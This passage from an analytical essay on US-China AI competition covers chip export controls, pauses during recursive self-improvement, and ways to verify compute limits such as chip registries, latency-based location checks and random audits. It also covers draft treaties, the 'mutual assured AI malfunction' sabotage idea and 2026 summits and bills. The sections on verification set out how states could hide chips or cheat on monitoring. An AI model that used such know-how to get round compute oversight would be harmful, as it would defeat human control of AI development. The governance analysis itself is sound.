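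China's AI chips don't seem to be catching up with America's yet. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that China's best AI chips were falling further behind. Epoch AI's forecasts also suggest that a memory shortage will hold Huawei back until at least 2028. Loosening the controls might not do much to weaken China's efforts to make its own chips. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said that getting restricted American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect. The executive dismissed the idea that importing them would slow China's move towards self-sufficiency.

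Amodei accepted in 2025 that China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years. He considered this almost irrelevant because he expected the critical period for AI to come between 2026 and 2030. On that view, it doesn't matter much if the controls eventually fail, as long as they hold through that period.

A long slowdown needs chip controls that last, as well as a large lead at the start. If American developers delayed a dangerous capability from 2028 to 2030, the controls would have to hold for two more years while China built more factories. Limits on chipmaking machines and their maintenance matter more for a long slowdown than limits on finished chips, because they determine how quickly China can replace the chips it can't buy.

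### How soon transformative AI arrives

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman argued in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026 that many decisions about chip controls depend on whether AI is accelerating towards superintelligence or about to level off. They wanted controls as tight as the government could enforce if superintelligence is achievable and China is racing towards it. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) reasoned the same way but reached the opposite conclusion. It argued that a blockade of a few years might secure a permanent advantage if superintelligence were near and required chips that only America had. Otherwise, controls would shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market and let Chinese suppliers replace them.

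In February, the Brookings article said that AI "seems to have hit a wall". It described the leading models as increasingly hard to tell apart, and noted that Zhipu had used only Chinese chips to build GLM-5, which had coding abilities similar to those of American models.

That premise looks much less plausible now, given the jump in OpenAI's perplexity figures in 2026 and the chip shortage that has since helped delay Zhipu's next model. But someone who still thinks transformative AI is decades away has little reason to accept the drawbacks of the controls for the sake of safety.

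New controls may also be of little use if transformative AI is very close. Chinese companies will keep using the chips they already own for years, so a ban on new sales would hardly affect the models they train in the next six months. Rented chips are an exception because, as Amodei pointed out in 2025, a government can cut off access to them at once. The November rule could therefore take effect faster than most controls. Controls seem most valuable if the dangerous period is between about one and ten years away, a range that includes Amodei's window of three to five years.

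### Slowing down while AI improves itself

The arithmetic above counts every month of progress as equal, but recursive self-improvement would make some months worth much more than others. Suppose automated AI researchers let American developers work at three times the normal pace, and the Americans then stop for a month. If Chinese developers are still working at the normal pace, they catch up by one month of normal progress. If they also have automated researchers and work three times as fast, they catch up by three months of normal progress. At that rate, a lead worth eight months of normal progress would last less than three months if the Americans remained stopped.

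A pause might do the most good once this process begins, because developers would then have the least time to check each new model. People who fear losing to China need not rule out a pause at that point, because how much it would help China depends heavily on whether China has reached the same stage. Chip controls could delay China, because AI systems that do research need a great many chips to run on.

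Lifland estimates that if developers had to wait 60–90 days before using each improved model in AI research, as Amodei proposes, AI would take over all AI research about two months later than otherwise and nearly all office work about 3.5–5 months later. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if it lasted throughout the period. Lifland stresses that the estimates are very uncertain, and he generously assumes that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. If China were unaffected, a five-month delay would use up more than half of an eight-month lead. The current US lead is just about long enough to accommodate Amodei's waiting period, and a lead of a year or more would leave a much larger margin.

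Theft could erase the lead. If China stole the weights of a model that could do AI research, it might make up months of work in a day, although it would still need chips to run the model. Amodei said Anthropic's delay was partly to gain time to secure its weights. A slowdown that prevents such a theft could protect more of the lead than it gives up.

### The November rule as a first test

If a protected lead lets American developers slow down, we should see them slow down more when controls on China tighten. The rule on rented chips took effect on 19 November 2026, and Tencent and Z.AI soon expected delays to their models. On 30 November, Anthropic announced its six-week delay and OpenAI proposed its limits on superintelligence.

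The timing fits the theory, but little else connects these events. Amodei justified the delay on safety grounds and compared its length with the gaps between American companies, not with the American lead over China. Anthropic had planned to start pretraining in November, so it may have decided on the delay before it knew about the rule. Its stock-market listing, on the day the rule took effect, also made a delay easier to afford whatever happened in China.

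The earlier pauses are also a problem for the theory. Anthropic and OpenAI paused parts of their work in April, August and September, when Chinese companies could still rent large numbers of American chips abroad, so slowdowns lasting weeks evidently did not require tighter controls.

The rule has also not had time to work, because data centres that already served Chinese customers can still apply for licences. Its effects will be hard to separate from those of the crackdown on distillation.

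Evidence from 2027 could be more useful. If China's lag grew to a year and several American developers then slowed down for months, citing the larger lead as a reason, the argument for controls would look much stronger. If the lag grew and the developers continued at full speed, that would suggest that competition with each other, or their government's wish to win, matters more than how close China is.

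## Agreements and laws that would slow everyone together

Bessent's argument also holds only if no arrangement could slow both countries together. People who believe this usually say an agreement would be hard to verify, because an AI model is just a file and easy to hide. But training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips running for months, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. An agreement could instead limit that hardware, or what developers do with it.

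### What an agreement would have to check

Most proposals measure training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a run uses. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, says that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and that governments were then starting to ask for closer scrutiny at 10²⁶. An H100 chip working at 40% of its peak speed does about 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days, so a 10²⁶ FLOP run of that length would need around 29,000 chips. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would draw about 40 megawatts.

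Governments could count advanced chips by setting up a registry that gives each one a unique ID. Makers, sellers and owners would report every transfer until the chip was destroyed. Belfield thinks a registry could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

Inspectors could check a small random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose an owner registers 500,000 chips and secretly moves 29,000 of them, just under 6%, to another site. If inspectors check 50 chips at random, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. But this check would not detect chips that were never registered. By ChinaTalk's median estimates, smuggled and Chinese-made chips supply almost half of the compute available to Chinese companies.

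Timing can show where a chip is. An inspector's server sends a coded message that only that chip can answer, then measures how long the reply takes. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip in Beijing can't answer a server in Frankfurt in less than about 52 milliseconds, while a chip in Frankfurt might take one or two. (Belfield gives the difference as a few microseconds, which is far too small.) An owner can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but can make it seem closer only by copying its secret key into another device, so the chip has to resist tampering.

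Satellite images can reveal large data centres, and Epoch AI used them to find Huawei's site at Horinger. Electricity use indicates roughly how many chips are running. But neither shows whether the chips are training a model or serving customers. A 40-megawatt cluster would be less than 0.2% of China's data-centre capacity, so an owner could hide it inside an ordinary site.

The hardest thing to check is what the chips are doing. In one proposal Belfield describes, an auditor sends small tasks to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that responds late may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns nothing about the work itself. But a chip serving customers is busy too, so the test works best on chips that are supposed to be idle. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because it consists largely of running the model, which looks much like serving customers. A limit on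 pretraining would be easier to check than a limit on all training, but would have the drawback Kaplan pointed out.

Chip designers could also build limits into the hardware. A chip might stop working unless its digital certificate was regularly renewed, or a large training run might need approval from several parties before it could start.

| What to check | What works now | What is still research or missing |
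|---|---|---|
| Chip stocks | Manufacturers' sales records, random audits | A shared registry, and a way to count smuggled and Chinese-made chips |
| Chip location | Timing a reply over a network | Tamper-resistant keys across the whole stock of chips |
| Data centres | Satellite images, estimates of power use | Reliable detection of small or disguised sites |
| Training runs | Reports from developers and cloud companies | Proof of what a chip is doing that doesn't reveal the model |
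| Compliance on site | Inspection methods from nuclear and chemical treaties | Rules for data centres that both countries accept |

Inspections could fill some of these gaps, but governments have often refused them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear plants, was founded in 1957 but got its model agreement on inspections only in the early 1970s. Soviet objections to inspectors held up arms control for years, and the first agreements relied on satellites and other methods that needed no permission. American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because they feared losing trade secrets. AI developers have the same worry, so Belfield suggests that inspectors check only randomly chosen racks in the largest data centres, to see whether anyone has tampered with the monitoring equipment.

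### How chip controls could help

Chip controls are relevant to an agreement partly because the supply chain they rely on makes it feasible to count AI chips. Belfield notes that each item on the list of controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips are done by only one to three companies. About 1 in 400,000 chips is an advanced AI chip, so governments could track these chips without burdening the makers of phones and cars.

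The controls also give Washington something to trade, and it could offer China better chips in return for inspections. The offer would have to go beyond the H200, which Bessent said in November was still the best chip China could buy. He noted a "paucity of orders" for it, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Blackwell chips or easier access to rented compute would probably interest Beijing more, but China could keep any chips it had received if the agreement collapsed. Belfield is less worried about this because new generations make old chips uncompetitive within a few years. Chips that need a renewed certificate would reduce the risk further, if engineers can make them secure.

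So far the two governments have bargained over chips in trade talks. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that Beijing was keeping the November rule separate from the trade truce, but retained "a re-escalation switch" in case Washington went further. If the United States gives China access to chips in exchange for minerals or tariff cuts, it will have less to offer in talks on AI safety.

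### Two draft agreements

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement borrows from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may not export nuclear material to countries that do not meet IAEA safeguards. A new International AI Agency would set safeguards for frontier training, and members would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that complied.

Belfield sets out four phases. Members first give chips IDs and create the registry. In the second phase, they start random audits and add a chain of custody, which makes the last recorded holder responsible if a chip goes missing. In the third, they require security features in new chips, such as location checks. Finally, they refuse chips to any country that stays outside the agency's system.

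A Gulf state that wanted 100,000 advanced chips would have to regulate frontier training at home, accept the agency's monitoring and account for every chip. Members would not sell to it until it complied, so it could not become a "compute haven" for developers trying to avoid the rules.

Belfield expected the agency to start without China, because of general hostility, Chinese objections to the chip controls and Western fears of espionage, so the agreement would not slow both countries at first. Unlike today's controls, it would let China regain access to the chips by accepting safeguards. Belfield admitted that it could still antagonise Beijing, encourage smuggling and seem to other countries to divide them unfairly into those allowed a powerful technology and those denied it. The plan also assumes that compute will continue to drive progress. Better algorithms, or training spread across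 many small sites, would make the plan less effective.

MIRI published a much stricter draft in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

| | Secure Chips Agreement | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Make frontier training safe and visible | Stop progress towards superintelligence |
| Who must join first | The US and the allies that make chips and chipmaking tools | The US and China, leading a wider coalition |
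| Training | Closer scrutiny above a threshold that rises over time | A ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, monitoring from 10²² |
| Research | No general ban | A ban on research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier |
| Chips | Members track them and withhold them from countries that don't comply | Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents goes into a monitored facility |

GPT-4 took about 20 times as much compute as the 10²⁴ FLOP that MIRI would allow. The strict limit on clusters leaves little room for a secret project, because sixteen H100s working at 40% of their peak speed would need about five years to do that much computation.

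A fixed limit becomes less effective as researchers learn to do more with the same compute, so MIRI also wants to restrict research. Research restrictions would be much harder to verify, since testing a good idea may take few chips. MIRI acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist. Belfield's early phases are more realistic because the United States and its allies could start them without China, and they would make a stricter agreement easier to verify later.

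### Would China cheat?

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), published by the National Institute for Public policy, an American defence think tank, argues that any such agreement would backfire because courts would make American companies obey it while the Communist Party made sure that Chinese companies did not. China is behind, so it would gain by speeding up while everyone else slowed down. The paper cites Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor record on arms control.

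They also consider verification almost impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign and because, they say, computing time, model weights and engineering talent can't be inspected or capped. (They disclose that Claude wrote most of the section containing this argument.) They would rather deny China as much technology as possible while the United States develops AI as fast as it can.

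A model's many uses are a good reason not to write a treaty about uses, but they are a weaker objection to a limit on training, which would apply whatever the model was for. Dodge and Hochberg also want strict controls on cloud access and on chips "already in the wild", which would require much of the tracking they consider impossible. Their account of Versailles describes a failure of enforcement more than of detection, since they say other countries knew about Germany's violations but lacked the will to respond. If Beijing saw a joint slowdown as a trap for the Americans, it would probably have welcomed the idea in September instead of calling it fearmongering.

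An agreement can also survive some cheating if the other side finds out in time. If both countries promised to work at half speed and China secretly continued at full speed, the United States would lose half a month of its lead for each month it failed to notice. An eight-month lead would last 16 months, or eight months if both had promised to stop completely. If the United States detected the cheating before its lead ran out, it could resume full speed and cut off chip sales. Recursive self-improvement would shorten these periods, perhaps greatly.

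Unmonitored Chinese chips are a more serious problem. If China hid the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, about a ninth of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, it could do 10²⁶ FLOP in a month. Outsiders would not notice so few missing, because ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total compute ranges from 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100 equivalents. Inspectors would have to count the chips at the factories. That may be feasible, since few Chinese factories can produce advanced processors or high-bandwidth memory. But China would have to let foreign inspectors into the factories that the US is trying to prevent from getting chipmaking machines.

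The task will also get harder as Chinese factories improve, because sales records from Nvidia and TSMC will cover less of China's stock of chips and the offer of American chips will be worth less. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's control over key technologies will last another five to ten years. Today, an agreement that limited only the very largest training runs looks possible to check with inspections and some tolerance for error. A strict cap like MIRI's would need access that neither government has offered.

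### Threatening sabotage instead

The sabotage proposal that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum criticise comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy*. It is meant to restrain both countries without a treaty. Neither should try to race ahead if it expects the other to respond by corrupting its training runs, damaging the equipment that cools or powers its chips, or even bombing its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. To make it more stable, they suggest that countries explain in advance how they would escalate, and that they build data centres far from cities.

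An advantage of the proposal is that it doesn't rely on promises. But it risks a war, and it works only if the other side believes the threat. Rendall and colleagues' doubts about such attacks suggest that the other side might not believe it.

Governments would also find it harder to tell when to act than they did with nuclear weapons. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a government would have to judge from outside whether a company's unreleased model was close to superintelligence. Attacking too early would destroy an ordinary commercial project, and attacking too late might not work. The threat also gives each country a reason to hide its data centres or spread them out, which would make an agreement harder to verify. Even if the threat worked, it would deter only the final push to superintelligence, and developers could go as fast as they liked until then.

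### The summits of 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI at three meetings in 2026 without agreeing to limit its development. In Beijing in May, they agreed to start talks between the two governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

Before Trump and Xi met again in Washington in September, Sam Altman suggested that they could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety. Neither leader seemed tempted by the idea. Trump wrote that the only guardrail America needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". In *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026), the policy analyst Paul Triolo said that an agreement was "a long way" off. He said that Xi wanted a serious dialogue on the safety of frontier models, but that the two countries had not settled basic matters such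 as which models to test and how.

The September summit produced the incident channel and the dialogue that Bessent described in November. The dialogue is on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reported that Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump continued to play down the danger.

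Bessent said the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations on its own. He added that this had "nothing to do with competition". China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). But Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that the dispute over chips and export controls remained unresolved. The rule on rented chips took effect on the day of the meeting.

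The promise about military decisions would be very hard to check, because an outsider can't tell whether a person or a program approved an attack. It also doesn't affect how fast companies train models. The part of the dialogue about testing may be more useful for a future slowdown, because the two sides can't agree to stop when a model reaches a dangerous capability unless they agree on how to measure it. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*.

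Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI, with Britain acting as an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*).

On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI might be close to improving itself with little or no human involvement. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails he wants countries to accept:

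1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these limits the size or speed of training, though a country that took the first one seriously might have to hold back a model it couldn't control. The third would matter most for a slowdown, because outside experts could give other governments evidence that a developer had kept its commitments. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed standards before the Miami summit and has offered to help other countries test models. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out that the plan needs both the United States and China. Britain can host the talks and lend testers,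 but it has little to offer Beijing on chips.

### American laws that would bind every domestic developer

The United States could slow its own developers without waiting for China. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills on frontier AI that were before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

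Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a more radical bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would criminalise some of today's AI, because it would ban systems with certain "precursor" traits as well as superintelligence.

| Bill | Main effect on American developers | How much of the US lead it could use up |
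|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Government evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Little, unless the government blocks a model |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Government approval before each release | Little, if developers keep training while they wait |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy; a discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm to others, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Anything from nothing to the whole lead, depending on the limits |
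| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | A ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced development | All of it eventually, unless China stops too |

These laws would restrain American rivals much better than foreign ones. A company that waited for approval under the MONITOR Act would know that its domestic competitors had to wait too. Congress can regulate a Chinese company that does business in the United States, but it can't stop that company from training a model in China. Requiring a licence for releases would also do little about an open-weight model that Americans could download from abroad.

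The bills also differ in what they would slow. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer could keep training a model and using it internally while waiting for permission to sell it. That would protect the public from a dangerous product but do less to slow recursive self-improvement, which happens inside the company. Hashim and colleagues say the act would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law. The administration has also told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, so it is already doing more to check them than its talk of winning the race suggests.

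The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the slowdown that Amodei and Altman have asked for, because it could limit how fast capabilities grow. A regulator could set the limit according to the size of the American lead, and tighten it if China agreed to a similar one. But most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start, and a limit that took effect in mid-2028 would miss much of the period Amodei considers critical.

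Domestic rules could make an international agreement easier too. A regulator with evaluators inside American companies could show Beijing that those companies had slowed down, which a promise from their chief executives can't do. Belfield's plan starts with national rules and builds the international agency on them. China already requires developers to register models before public release, so both countries would have a regulator to build on, although neither country yet monitors the other's training.

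None of the four bills is likely to pass soon. A new Congress takes office in January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses. Casar wants the next Congress to prioritize a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. That would target the process many people fear most, but if the United States acted alone, it could also lose its lead faster than under any other limit.
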